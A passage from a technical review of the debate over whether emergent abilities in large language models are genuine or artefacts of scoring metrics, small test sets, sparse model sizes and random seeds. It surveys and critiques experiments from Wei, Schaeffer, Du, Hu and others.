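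Lu and colleagues tested this idea in *Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models just In-Context Learning?* (2024). According to Berti and colleagues, the experiment covered 22 tasks and four model families: GPT-3, T5, LLaMA and Falcon. The researchers separated the effects of examples in the prompt and instruction tuning, which is further training on tasks phrased as instructions. Without examples, the models did only slightly better than guessing on all but two tasks. The exceptions were Hindu Knowledge, which mostly tests memory, and Nonsense Word Grammar, which tests formal knowledge of language.

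Lu and colleagues concluded that the supposed emergent abilities come from a combination of in-context learning, memory and linguistic knowledge. They also argued that instruction tuning probably works by triggering in-context learning implicitly, without examples. The two exceptions, Nonsense Word Grammar and Hindu Knowledge, weaken their case only slightly, because Wei and colleagues had listed only Hindu Knowledge of the two as emergent. They had classed Nonsense Word Grammar as a task that improves smoothly.

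The experiment is better evidence that the examples were necessary than that they were the whole cause. Examples also show a model what form the answer should take. Without them, a model might know the answer to a sum but write it in a sentence when exact-match scoring accepts only a number. If in-context learning were sufficient, all few-shot tasks should jump when it appears. Yet GPT-3 had to be larger to add four- and five-digit numbers than three-digit ones, although it saw worked examples in both cases. With PaLM, some tasks jumped at one model size and others at another. In-context learning may have removed one obstacle that many tasks shared, while other obstacles specific to each task remained.

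Berti and colleagues doubt that the result still applies, because models have improved so much since. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 had scored 87.7 percent on a set of PhD-level science questions. That score shows later models can do far more than the ones Lu and colleagues tested, but it doesn't show what produces the ability. Later models also had extensive further training, which Lu and colleagues would expect to trigger in-context learning even when the prompt contains no examples. Answering Lu and colleagues would require an experiment that separates these effects in newer models.

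Havlík (2025) raises a more philosophical objection in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, arguing that a prompt can't be separated from the model's own ability. A network only turns inputs into outputs, and to its neurons a worked example is just another pattern of input. On this view, an ability that needs examples still belongs to the model and can still be emergent. This is a fair point about the word "emergent", but it doesn't affect the search for a common cause, because a researcher can remove the examples, leave the network unchanged and see which scores fall together.

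### Telling the causes apart

Small test sets can also make several benchmarks look alike. One of LaMDA's eight tasks, on logical arguments, had 32 questions. A score near 50 percent on a test that size has a standard error of about 9 percentage points. Small sets can hide low success rates on many exact-match tests at once.

Zhao recommends several checks before anyone accepts a jump as a new ability, including changing the metric, varying the prompt and removing the examples. Running checks like these on several benchmarks together can help distinguish the possible causes. A jump may have more than one cause, so evidence for one doesn't rule out the others.

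| Candidate common cause | What it can do | Observation that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared metric | Make each curve steep | The same outputs improve gradually under a smooth score |
| Small test sets | Make low scores look like zeros | With many more questions, the smaller models score above zero |
| Wide gaps between sizes | Make separate rises appear at one model | With more sizes in between, the benchmarks rise at different models |
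| Shared real ability | Lift every task that needs it | Removing that ability, for example by taking the worked examples out of the prompt, lowers those scores together and leaves other tasks unchanged |

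## The evidence that jumps follow the scoring rule

If a shared metric causes the jumps, scoring the same outputs with a smoother metric should remove them. Srivastava and colleagues (2022) saw signs of this when they introduced BIG-Bench. Berti and colleagues report that the most abrupt rises were on tasks such as detecting figures of speech, identifying chemical elements and doing a modified form of arithmetic, and that they disappeared under metrics that give partial credit.

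Wei and colleagues made a similar check on six BIG-Bench tasks where LaMDA's scores jumped. They measured each model's cross-entropy on the correct answers, reasoning that if it fell where the usual score was flat, the smaller models were making progress that the usual score didn't capture. This happened on all six tasks. Models with up to about 27 billion parameters scored close to zero or no better than guessing, yet their cross-entropy improved with size. Wei and colleagues still counted the tasks as emergent, because they couldn't predict from the falling cross-entropy at what size the usual score would rise, and because some tasks also jumped under partial-credit metrics.

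Schaeffer and colleagues then turned the idea into predictions, which they tested on GPT-3's arithmetic, on published BIG-Bench results and on image models.

### Rescoring GPT-3's arithmetic

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the four GPT-3 models that OpenAI offered online in March 2023, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. Each model saw two worked examples, then either multiplied two two-digit numbers or added two four-digit numbers. When answers had four or five digits, exact-match accuracy stayed low for the smaller models and then jumped. Token edit distance, calculated from the same outputs, improved steadily with size.

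The researchers then generated more test problems to see whether the smaller models' low scores were really zeros. All four models did better than chance on both tasks, even under exact match. As answers got longer, exact-match scores fell geometrically and edit distance grew nearly in proportion to length, roughly as the p^L model predicts.

Rescoring is a strong design because the models, prompts and answers stay the same, so only the metric can explain why one curve bends and the other doesn't. The larger test also undercuts the claim that the smaller models lacked the ability altogether, since they sometimes got the whole answer right.

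Older figures for three-digit addition fit the same explanation. Berti and colleagues cite Ganguli and colleagues (2022), who found accuracy of 1 percent at 6 billion parameters, 8 percent at 13 billion and 80 percent at 175 billion. If each answer consists of three independent tokens, the cube roots of these scores give accuracies per token of about 22, 43 and 93 percent. Accuracy per token rises by 21 points as model size roughly doubles and by 50 points over the next 13-fold increase, so it rises no faster per doubling. But this calculation assumes the p^L model, so it can't confirm that the model is right.

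The main weakness of the GPT-3 test is that Schaeffer and colleagues could test only four of the eight model sizes that Wei and colleagues list. They could not test the 13-billion-parameter model, where the jump in three-digit arithmetic first appeared. The last step in the test, from 6.7 to 175 billion parameters, is a 26-fold increase. Edit distance could have improved gradually or all at once across that gap, and the chart would look the same.

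Berti and colleagues also point out that the edit-distance curves are irregular for some answer lengths, and that Schaeffer and colleagues compare the curves with their formula only by eye, without error bounds or a statistical test. They question whether edit distance measures arithmetic at all, since an answer with only one token wrong can be off by 7,000.

The mirage argument is about errors per token, so the size of the numerical error matters little here. A more serious worry is that a model can reduce its edit distance without learning to add. It might learn how many digits the answer should have, or guess the first digit from the size of the numbers, and still be unable to carry. The smooth curve would then partly reflect progress in something other than addition.

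Another objection concerns the chart for the larger test set. Its vertical axis is logarithmic, so the step from 10 to 100 percent takes up only as much space as the step from 1 to 10 percent. Berti and colleagues note that exact match on longer answers still rises from below 10 percent to nearly 100 percent at the largest model, and they conclude that the jump has not disappeared. They are right about exact match, but Schaeffer and colleagues had predicted that it would follow the steep curve of their formula. The larger test shows that small models sometimes succeed, and the evidence for steady improvement is the edit-distance result.

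### Searching BIG-Bench for jumps

Schaeffer and colleagues couldn't rescore most of the other models with reported jumps, because the developers had released neither the models nor their outputs. They turned to published BIG-Bench scores instead. If jumps come from metrics, they should cluster under a few sharp ones. To search for jumps automatically, the researchers used BIG-Bench's own measure of sharpness, which they call the emergence score. For a model family with scores y₁, y₂, … in order of size, it is

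E = s × (max y − min y) / √(median of (yᵢ − yᵢ₋₁)²)

Here s is −1 if the best score comes from a smaller model than the worst score, and +1 otherwise. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compares this formula with BIG-Bench's measure of linearity, which uses the mean instead of the median. One large step raises the mean but barely affects the median. A model family scoring 2, 3, 4, 5 and 45 therefore has an emergence score of 43 but a linearity of only about 2.1, while steady steps of 10 points from 5 to 45 give 4 on both measures.

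BIG-Bench has 39 preferred metrics, each used as the main score for at least one task. Possible emergence appeared under at most 5 of them, including exact match, multiple-choice grade and ROUGE-L-Sum, which are all sharp.

According to Berti and colleagues, the search counted only emergence scores above 100. Even a rise from 0 to 100 percent passes this cutoff only if the typical step between neighbouring models is under one percentage point. They give the example of four models scoring 5, 10, 20 and 90 percent, where the emergence score is only 8.5 although most people would call the last step a jump.

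The formula also fails completely for model families with few sizes. PaLM has three sizes and so only two steps between them, and the median of two squared steps is their average. The highest possible emergence score is then 2, which a family gets by improving in two equal steps. A family that jumps, with scores of 0, 0 and 100, gets only 1.4. No cutoff can make the formula pick out jumps in such a family, yet PaLM accounts for 42 of the 67 BIG-Bench tasks on Wei's list of emergent abilities.

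Schaeffer and colleagues therefore checked the tasks that Wei had labelled by hand, in addition to using the emergence score. The labelled jumps appeared under only 4 of the 39 metrics, and more than 92 percent of them were under multiple-choice grade or exact match.

### What the 92 percent figure depends on

That figure means little without a base rate, the share of all BIG-Bench tasks that use the same two metrics. If 92 percent of all tasks use them, about 92 percent of the jumps would appear under them even if metrics had no effect. Schaeffer and colleagues don't report the base rate. The table shows how much the interpretation of the figure depends on it.

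| Share of all tasks using the two metrics | How much more often those tasks jump than others |
|---|---|
| 50% | 11.5 times |
| 70% | 4.9 times |
| 80% | 2.9 times |
| 90% | 1.3 times |
| 92% | equally often |

The base rate of shared scoring rules is probably high. In *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2023) analysed 134 BIG-Bench tasks after filtering out unsuitable ones. They mention only exact match, multiple-choice grade and ROUGE-L-Sum when explaining how they put all the scores on one scale.

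The number of metrics gives a rough upper limit on how many tasks could use the two common ones. Ye and colleagues note that BIG-Bench defines one preferred metric for each task. If so, the 37 other preferred metrics must belong to at least 37 tasks. Wei and colleagues classified 210 tasks, so at most 173 of them, or 82 percent, could use the two common metrics. If 173 did, those tasks would be about two and a half times as likely to jump as the rest.

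This limit is uncertain because many BIG-Bench tasks have subtasks, and one task might account for several metrics. For example, five of the 39 metrics are scores for gender bias or gender stereotypes. If only 20 tasks used other metrics, the ratio would fall to about 1.2, which is too close to 1 to support much of a conclusion.

Even an exact base rate wouldn't settle the question, because metrics aren't assigned to tasks at random. A task that measures bias has no chance-level score from which an ability could emerge, so a lack of jumps there provides little evidence about its metric. The finding that at most 5 of 39 metrics showed emergence has the same problem. It also gives a metric used for one task as much weight as a metric used for a hundred. Comparing different tasks can suggest that metrics matter, but testing whether they do requires scoring the same task with two metrics.

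### LaMDA under the Brier score

BIG-Bench includes LaMDA's outputs, so Schaeffer and colleagues could rescore them. They chose tasks on which LaMDA's score jumped under the multiple-choice grade metric, and the jumps disappeared under the Brier score.

This is the most direct evidence on BIG-Bench, but it covers very few tasks. Berti and colleagues count three tasks and say that one, on Swahili and English proverbs, did not jump under multiple-choice grade either. That leaves two tasks in one model family. Schaeffer and colleagues list their lack of access to PaLM, Gopher and Chinchilla as a limitation.

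The Brier score can also improve when a model becomes less confident without getting any better at the task. On two-option questions, a small model might guess confidently, giving the correct option a probability of 0.9 half the time and 0.1 the other half. Its average Brier score is 0.41. A larger model that guesses more cautiously, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, gets 0.26. The score improves by more than a third, although both models are guessing at random and are right half the time.

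Something similar happened in LaMDA. On three multiple-choice tasks, Wei and colleagues found that larger models gave less extreme probabilities. Among the smaller models, the average log-probabilities of correct and incorrect answers moved together as size increased, separating only around the size where accuracy rose. Some of the smooth improvement before the jump may therefore have come from less extreme probabilities. To find out how much, researchers would need to check whether the probability of the correct option rose relative to the others, not just whether Brier scores improved.

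### How many jumps chance could produce

Schaeffer and colleagues also suspect that some reported jumps are flukes. BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families, and with so many combinations a few will show a jump by chance. They put the number of combinations at about a million, but multiplying the three figures gives only about 88,000. Even that is too many for Wei's list, which covers only three families and has one preferred metric per task.

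The effect of chance depends mostly on the number of questions in the test. A model that guesses on 100 two-option questions gets at least 70 right about once in 25,000 attempts. On 32 such questions, as in LaMDA's task on logical arguments, it gets at least 23 right (72 percent) about once in 100 attempts.

Luck is therefore a reasonable explanation for an isolated jump on a tiny test, but a poor one for most of Wei's list, which includes nearly a third of the 210 tasks. It also can't easily explain why modified arithmetic jumped in both GPT-3 and LaMDA.

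### Creating jumps in image models

The remaining test works in the opposite direction. Schaeffer and colleagues changed the metric to try to make smoothly improving image models appear to jump. They chose image models because they knew of no reports of abrupt new abilities in them.

Their simplest example uses networks that read handwritten digits from the standard MNIST collection. Accuracy on single digits rose smoothly as the networks grew. When the researchers gave credit only if a network classified every digit in a group correctly, the smooth rise became a jump. As with exact match, a network that reads 70 percent of digits correctly gets ten out of ten right only 3 percent of the time, while one that reads 98 percent correctly does so 82 percent of the time. The p^L formula is better justified here than in addition, because the network classifies each image separately and an error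 on one doesn't affect the next.

They also trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, to classify handwritten characters from the Omniglot collection. Requiring several correct answers in a row again produced a jump.

The third example uses autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then try to rebuild it. The average error in the rebuilt images fell smoothly as the networks grew. Schaeffer and colleagues then invented a metric that measures the share of images whose error is below a cutoff. With certain cutoffs, the networks suddenly seemed to gain the ability to rebuild images.

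In an interview about the work of Schaeffer and colleagues, Miranda compared this test to an experiment in which the researcher changes one variable and observes the effect. The test shows that a metric alone can create a jump, which even Berti and colleagues accept, but it doesn't show that metrics created the jumps in language models. The researchers could choose group sizes and cutoffs that gave the shape they wanted, and a similar shape doesn't imply a similar cause. For example, they showed the Omniglot curve beside GPT-3's jump on MMLU. The Omniglot jump comes from requiring several correct answers at once, but MMLU grades each question separately, so its jump must have had another cause.

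### What the authors concluded and what the press reported

In their May 2023 preprint, Schaeffer and colleagues wrote that metric choice is "likely wholly responsible for emergent abilities". In the final version, presented at the NeurIPS conference that December, they softened this to "possibly responsible for some claimed emergent abilities".

Caballero and colleagues (2022) had proposed that performance follows one power law up to some size and a different one after it, which would make the jumps real. The preprint contrasts this with the mirage argument, but the final version allows that both could be true, with some abilities appearing abruptly and others only seeming to. Both versions warn against reading them as a claim that large language models cannot have emergent abilities.

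News coverage often left this warning out. *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), an article from Stanford's own AI institute, HAI, told readers not to worry about accidentally creating artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. The paper contains no experiment on that question. The article also says there are 29 metrics, but the paper has 39. Schaeffer contributed to the stronger message by telling the institute that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric" and that if general intelligence emerges, "we should be able to see it coming".

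Schaeffer and colleagues drew smooth curves through results they already had, so their experiments did not test whether a jump could be forecast. Ye and colleagues tried forecasting with a small neural network trained on 56,000 BIG-Bench results. When they withheld results at random, the network's predictions explained more than 95 percent of the variation in the missing scores. When they withheld all results from the largest GPT-3 model, the predictions explained about 70 percent, and for the largest PaLM model only 15 percent. The network was predicting the tasks' usual scores, many of them all-or-nothing, so smooth scores might have been easier to forecast.

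Vice's *Scary 'Emergent' AI Abilities Are Just a 'Mirage' Produced by Researchers* also changed the meaning of the term, describing an emergent ability as one that a model suddenly displays although nobody designed it to. It mentions a television report that Google's chatbot Bard could translate Bengali without having been trained to. That is a claim about novelty, whereas the experiments tested whether abilities appear sharply and unpredictably. A model could learn an unplanned skill gradually, and changing the metric would not affect whether the skill was planned.

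Quanta Magazine (2024) reported that the models got more and more digits right as they grew, which suggests that their ability to add improves gradually and predictably.

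## The evidence that some jumps survive a change of scoring rule

Schaeffer and colleagues showed that changing the metric can remove some jumps and create others, but they did not show that metrics cause all jumps. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on what happens inside neural networks, concludes that the choice of metric explains only some of the reported cases. Researchers have also seen sharp changes in continuous scores, in the loss on single examples and in the networks themselves. According to the review, researchers do not yet know which jumps in behaviour reflect a change in a model's internal mechanisms.

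### What would count as evidence

A steep curve proves little by itself, because rescaling the vertical axis can flatten it. Suppose five models score 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 percent. On an ordinary axis, the last step looks like a jump, but on a logarithmic axis the scores form a straight line. Any series of rising scores can be rescaled to look like a straight line or a sudden jump. So when a jump disappears under a new metric, we can't tell from that alone which metric better reflects the models' ability.

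A kink, or sudden change of slope, is harder to produce in this way. Taking logarithms bends a curve gradually, so it neither adds a kink nor removes one. But if a chart has only a few widely spaced models, nobody can tell a kink from a gentle bend. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023), a study of abrupt changes during training, defines the break in a curve f as the point t with the largest value of

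[f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)]

The formula subtracts the change over the previous interval Δ from the change over the next one. It finds the sharpest bend in a curve, but even a gently rounded curve has one, so finding it doesn't show that a break is real.

Researchers can also train many models that differ only in their random seed. If the results form two clusters with nothing between them, rescaling the scores can narrow the gap but can't fill it. A metric with a threshold can create such clusters, so researchers should check whether they also appear in a smooth score.

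A fall in performance before a jump is another sign that the jump would survive a change of scoring rule. A rescaling that keeps the scores in order cannot turn a steady rise into a fall followed by a rise. Wei cites tasks on which performance drops over several model sizes and then rises sharply, and doubts that a different metric would make them look smooth.

Finally, researchers can look inside the network for a mechanism that appears when the score rises, then add or remove it and see whether the score changes too. Zhao recommends searching for internal measures that start to change before the score jumps.

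### A kink in the loss on transliteration

Wei and colleagues rescored six LaMDA tasks with cross-entropy. On the three where the model writes out an answer (transliteration from the phonetic alphabet, modified arithmetic and unscrambling words), the cross-entropy curve bends at the model size where the usual score jumps. In a later reply to critics, Wei accepts that the curve for modified arithmetic is slightly smoother than the usual score. The best example is transliteration, where Wei points to "a large kink" in the curve. This kink is hard to explain with the mirage argument, because cross-entropy has no threshold and doesn't require several tokens to be right at once.

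Wei and colleagues also tried every metric that BIG-Bench offers for three generative tasks, including some that give partial credit, such as BLEU. Scores jumped under all of them. This is weaker evidence, because BLEU rewards runs of up to four words that match a reference text. BLEU scores can therefore rise sharply, as exact-match scores can on a four-token answer.

A change in how Google trained LaMDA may explain the kink in cross-entropy. According to figures from Wei and colleagues, Google trained the versions with 1.1 to 29 billion parameters on 132 to 142 billion tokens each. It trained the next version, with about 68 billion parameters, on 292 billion tokens, and the largest on 674 billion. The curves bend at the step where Google began increasing the amount of training text along with the number of parameters.

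The charts' horizontal axis is training compute, which counts the extra text but doesn't distinguish it from extra parameters. Phonetic spelling is rare in ordinary writing, so a model may need a lot of text before it has seen enough examples. The change in training could also explain why the curves for three different tasks bend at the same place. Wei's example shows that a smooth score can have a kink, but it can't show that scale alone produced the kink, because there is only one model at each size and the training recipe changed at the step where the kink appears.

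### Three scores that turn at the same loss

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) avoided part of this problem by ordering models by pretraining loss instead of size or compute. They trained their three main models on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, for 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens each, and tested a saved copy of each model about every 43 billion tokens.

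On eight of their 12 tasks, scores improved from the start. The four tasks with a critical loss, MMLU, GSM8K and their Chinese counterparts, all turned at about 2.2. Du and colleagues describe the curve for these tasks with a simple rule, where L is pretraining loss, η is the threshold and a score of 0 means guessing:

score = 0 if L ≥ η, and f(L) if L < η

The function f rises gradually as L falls, so the curve has a kink but no jump. The kink looks like a jump on a chart of model sizes if one model's loss is just above 2.2 and the next model's is far below it.

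Du and colleagues then rescored MMLU and the Chinese exam, C-Eval, with two continuous metrics: the Brier score and the average probability of the correct option. Accuracy and both continuous metrics started improving at about the same loss. The probability of the correct option is a particularly good check because the correct answers are spread evenly over four options, so a model that ignores the question averages 0.25 however confident it is. A small test set can't explain the flat stretch before the improvement on MMLU, because with 14,042 test questions the standard error of a guessing model's accuracy is only about 0.4 percentage points.

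The Brier score improved before the threshold, but Du and colleagues argue that this wasn't progress on the task, because a model can improve its score just by becoming less confident. They add up the squared gaps between the model's probabilities and the correct values (1 for the right option, 0 for the others) over all four options, so a model that always gives each option a probability of 0.25 scores 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75. Only a score below 0.75 shows that a model does better than guessing, and their models scored below 0.75 only once the loss had passed the threshold.

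The same objection applies to the LaMDA tasks that Schaeffer and colleagues rescored. Du and colleagues calculate that only the largest LaMDA model did better on those tasks than assigning equal probability to every option, assuming that Schaeffer and colleagues had divided each score by the number of options. The smaller models would then have improved smoothly from worse than guessing to about as good as guessing. Havlík describes the debate as shifting from whether a metric is continuous to how its values compare with a baseline for the task.

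### What a score at chance level can hide

A model may be improving even while its score stays flat at the level of guessing. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) points out that a model answering a multiple-choice question has to find the right answer and then match it to the right letter. Researchers call the matching step symbol binding, and *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering* (2022) reports that models differ greatly in how well they do it.

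Suppose a model knows the answers to a share k of the questions, can match a known answer to its letter in a share b of cases, and otherwise gives each option a probability of 0.25. The average probability of the correct option is then

0.25 + 0.75 × k × b

If k rises steadily from 0.1 to 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 over four models while b goes from 0 to 0, 0.5 and 1, the score is 25, 25, 36 and 55 percent. The metric is continuous and the upturn is real, but knowledge (k) improved at a constant rate, and only the ability to use the answer format (b) changed suddenly. Scores in many subjects would then turn upward together because of one new skill.

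Du and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt that format explains everything. RACE, a reading test, also uses multiple-choice exam questions with worked examples in the prompt, yet scores on it improved from the start. Du and colleagues suspect the difference is due to difficulty, since RACE supplies an article containing the answers, while MMLU requires specialist knowledge. GSM8K has no answer options, so symbol binding can't explain its threshold. But they scored GSM8K only by exact match, so their check with continuous metrics covers just two exams of the same type.

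The turn also depends on three training runs. Du and colleagues trained 28 smaller models, with up to 6 billion parameters, on up to 500 billion tokens, and none did clearly better than guessing on the four tasks.

### Success rates too low for ordinary tests

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, kept the all-or-nothing metric but improved its resolution. Their method, PassUntil, has a model answer the same question repeatedly until r answers are correct, where r is usually 1 or 2. If this takes K attempts, the estimated success rate is r/K. They allowed up to 100,000 attempts, enough to detect success rates of about 1 in 100,000.

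They tested two families of models with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters. The tasks included HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and guessing films from emojis, which researchers had often cited as a sudden ability. Success rates on these tasks rose steadily and followed nearly the same formula as the exact-match curve in the mirage argument. Taking logarithms twice turns that formula into a straight line with slope −α, where α is a positive exponent and c is a constant:

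ln(−ln(success rate)) = ln c − α × ln N

A line fitted to the smaller models predicted a success rate of 0.24 percent for the 2.4-billion-parameter model on the emoji task, and the true rate was 0.26 percent. On HumanEval, a separate fit for each question predicted 5.99 percent, almost exactly the true rate. These results support Schaeffer and colleagues' argument, because an ordinary test would have scored most of the early progress as zero.

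The results differed on eight other tasks, which test in-context learning with examples deliberately unlike those in a model's training data. On five of these tasks, the line bent so that α grew with model size, which Hu and colleagues call accelerated emergence. On the other three, the smallest models never succeeded in 100,000 attempts, so the shape of the curve remains unknown.

The bend matters because requiring several correct steps can't produce it. Hu and colleagues prove that if the loss on each step follows its own power law, the line for the whole answer is either straight or bends the other way. Easy steps improve quickly at first, and then the hardest step limits further improvement. The p^L formula can make exact-match scores look steep, but an increase in α means underlying performance is improving faster than a power law.

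Hu and colleagues suggest that a network may contain several mechanisms for the same task. One that improves slowly would dominate in small models, and one that improves faster would take over in larger models. A curve based on two mechanisms fitted their results better than the usual formula, but it has four adjustable constants instead of two, so it would probably fit better even if the idea were wrong. They also describe their test of the idea as superficial.

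Each of the eight tasks also had only 20 questions, which Hu and colleagues pooled on the assumption that they were about equally hard. If their difficulty varied, pooling can make growth appear to accelerate when it doesn't. Suppose α is 1 for every question, but half the questions need models 100 times as large as the other half. In one such case, a tenfold increase in size raises the pooled success rate from 45 to 68 percent, and the next raises it to 95 percent. The apparent α rises from 0.31 in the first step to 0.90 in the second, although growth did not accelerate on any single question. At very low success rates, pooling has the opposite effect and makes growth look slower, so this objection is strongest for tasks on which the models already succeeded about half the time.

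PassUntil also doesn't work on multiple-choice tests, where even a model that picks answers at random soon passes. It therefore can't resolve the disagreement about MMLU.

### Identical training, different abilities

These studies mostly trained one model at each size. For *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Rosie Zhao and colleagues instead trained small transformers from hundreds of random seeds, with 200 at each size in the main experiment. Those models learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits, writing the answer backwards with hints to mark each digit's position. The researchers then tested them on 40-digit numbers.

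At many sizes, the results fell into two clusters. Some models added the longer numbers well, while others trained the same way nearly always failed. As the models grew, the most common result jumped from failure to success, but the share of models with more than 20 percent accuracy generally rose gradually, and so did the average accuracy of those models.

An invented example shows how a gradual change in the odds can look like a jump. Suppose a model scores 90 percent if it learns a skill and 5 percent if it doesn't, and the chance of learning it rises with size:

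| Model size | Chance of learning the skill | Average score over many seeds | Most common score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 10% | 13.5% | 5% |
| Second | 30% | 30.5% | 5% |
| Third | 50% | 47.5% | 5% or 90% |
| Fourth | 70% | 64.5% | 90% |
| Largest | 90% | 81.5% | 90% |

A developer who trains one model at each size never sees the average. With these odds, the series has a 57 percent chance of showing a single jump from 5 to 90 with no later drop, and that jump could come at any of the four steps. Rosie Zhao and colleagues found similar variety in a counting task with 250 seeds, where one seed gave a sudden jump and another an almost straight rise. They note that sharing a seed does not meaningfully connect networks of different sizes, so each of these series is a set of independent draws.

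To check whether exact match had created the clusters, the researchers switched to loss. For each sum, they took the highest loss on any token of the correct answer, because errors were rare and averaging over a long answer would have hidden them. They then averaged these values over all the sums, and the clusters remained. But a continuous score can still change sharply, as p^L does, and using the worst token makes occasional failures count heavily. A test with ordinary loss would be more convincing.

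### Clusters in MMLU and grammar

The researchers ran such a test in their MMLU experiment. To avoid 80 full training runs, they took Qwen2.5-0.5B, an open model with half a billion parameters, reset its last attention layer and output layer to random values, and continued training it on news text and MMLU questions.

When 5 percent of the training text was MMLU questions, most models scored near zero. At 10 percent, the models split into one cluster near zero and another at or above 25 percent, the score expected from guessing. Above 20 percent, all the models scored about 25 percent or higher. The clusters at 10 percent also appeared in ordinary loss, where a statistical test rejected a single cluster with p < 0.001. Some mixtures produced clusters in loss but not in accuracy. The models' loss on their training text formed a single smooth peak, so the split wasn't just the result of some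 runs going badly overall.

However, a score near zero on a four-option test is much worse than guessing. The models in the lower cluster weren't giving valid answers. Rosie Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the split reflects whether a model learned the multiple-choice format. The jump survives a change of metric, but it isn't a jump in knowledge of history or physics. The method also only imitates repeated pretraining, because most of each network came from the same finished model.

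A grammar experiment avoids the problem of answer format. Small transformers learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fitted two rules. One rule moves the main auxiliary verb to the front, which is correct English, and the other moves whichever auxiliary comes first. The two rules give different questions for the test sentences. For "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the correct rule gives "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" and the other gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?"

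With three layers, the 80 models formed one broad group at around 70 percent. With six layers, most scored 100 percent and some scored 0. The models again formed clusters when measured by loss. The design of the test encourages a split, because each rule gives a score of either 100 percent or 0 and the training questions never favour either rule. Most benchmarks don't contrast two rules so neatly, so their scores may not split in this way.

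### How random clusters revise both positions

These results suggest that a smooth score won't always turn a jump into steady progress. In the addition and grammar experiments, models either learned a skill or failed to, and the difference was visible in their loss. The results also count against the idea that each ability has a critical model size. Some networks learned to add long numbers at sizes where most failed, so a jump in one series of models doesn't show that a smaller model couldn't have learned the skill.

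A real threshold remained, but it came earlier than the apparent jump. No network could add the longer numbers until it had at least three layers in one set of tests, or two attention heads per layer in another. At that point a cluster of successful models appeared abruptly, though most models still failed. In the counting task, one-layer networks were almost perfect at the lengths they had trained on but failed at longer ones, however wide they were.

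The counting task also complicates the argument based on scores that fall before they rise. As networks became wider, average accuracy first fell and then rose, but among networks that scored above 50 percent, it rose throughout. The overall average fell because networks became less likely to succeed. Changing the metric would not remove such a fall, but the fall doesn't mean that successful models became less able.

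The researchers trained separate models for addition, counting, MMLU and grammar, so the experiments can't show whether one lucky training run would make scores jump on several benchmarks at once.

It is also unclear how much luck matters in larger models. *PolyPythias* (2025), a study of fifty pretraining runs of small Pythia models, found that benchmark performance was largely stable across seeds. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the predictions of models trained from different seeds and found that they first became more alike and then diverged. Only the larger models later grew more alike again. Studies of small models may therefore overstate the role of chance. But models that agree on average could still differ in rare skills, since the same paper found less agreement on infrequent words.

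### Abrupt changes during training

Researchers had already seen abrupt changes within single training runs. In 2022, Olsson and colleagues linked a sudden improvement at in-context learning to induction heads. These are a type of attention head, the part of a transformer that brings in information from earlier tokens. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts that the same token will follow it again.

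Such changes can be abrupt and still happen at a predictable time. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) gives a formula for the number of training updates before induction heads appear. Doubling the number of text passages per update cuts the number of updates by about 28 percent, and doubling the passages' length cuts it by about 34 percent. The researchers checked six combinations with three seeds each.

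Loss on training examples can show no sign of a jump in performance. In grokking, which Power and colleagues described in 2022, this loss levels off long before the jump.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an internal change causes the jump. It examined Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds each. One task was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. All ten models at each of the two largest sizes learned it, but some smaller ones never did. Among the models that learned it, the timing varied from seed to seed, and larger models learned it earlier on average.

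In each run examined, the probability of the correct token stayed very low and then shot up between two saved copies of the model. Steady progress could still produce this pattern, because an even fall in loss looks like a late jump in probability. If the loss on a token falls from 8 to 6, 4, 2 and 0, its probability goes from 0.0003 to 0.002, 0.02, 0.14 and 1.

Changing the network itself gives better evidence. Baherwani and colleagues took the attention patterns of 16 heads from a copy of the network saved just after the jump and imposed them on a copy saved just before it. The earlier copy could then do most of what the later one could. They had picked the heads that helped most when transferred one at a time, which favours a strong result, but the experiment still shows that the earlier copy was missing little besides those patterns.

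Baherwani and colleagues also trained transformers on artificial puzzles with a known correct attention pattern. The loss itself stayed flat for long periods and then dropped sharply. Pushing the network's attention towards the correct pattern removed the flat stretch. The tasks were simple and the models small, and they leave open whether the same happens with more sophisticated abilities.

### Sudden steps inside a smooth average

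A smooth fall in overall loss could be the average of thousands of sudden improvements in individual skills, each at a different time. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) grouped examples whose loss changed in similar ways during training, and found abrupt improvements in arithmetic and English text that didn't show up in the overall loss.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, found the same pattern at a much larger scale. They tracked the loss on individual tokens in more than 110 training runs, with models of 290 million to 6 billion parameters and up to 300 billion training tokens. Each token's loss typically stayed high, fell over a short part of training and then levelled off. The researchers could use the timing and typical shape of these drops to reconstruct how fast the overall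 loss fell.

This weakens one step of the mirage argument. Schaeffer and colleagues assume that the error rate on a task's tokens falls smoothly as models grow. Smooth scaling laws for overall loss don't establish this, because they would hold even if the loss on a particular task fell in a few steps. Testing the assumption requires measuring the loss on that task's tokens.

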